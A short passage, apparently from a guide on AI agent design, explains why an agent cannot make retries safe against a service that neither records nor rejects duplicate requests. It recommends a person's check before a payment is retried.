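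If the service offers no such record and doesn't reject duplicates, the agent can't make a retry safe by keeping its own log, because the log shows only what the agent requested, not what the service did. The agent then has to risk either sending the message twice or not sending it at all. A duplicate email to an accountant is a smaller problem than a missing one, but if the request was a payment, the agent should stop and ask a person to check the account.
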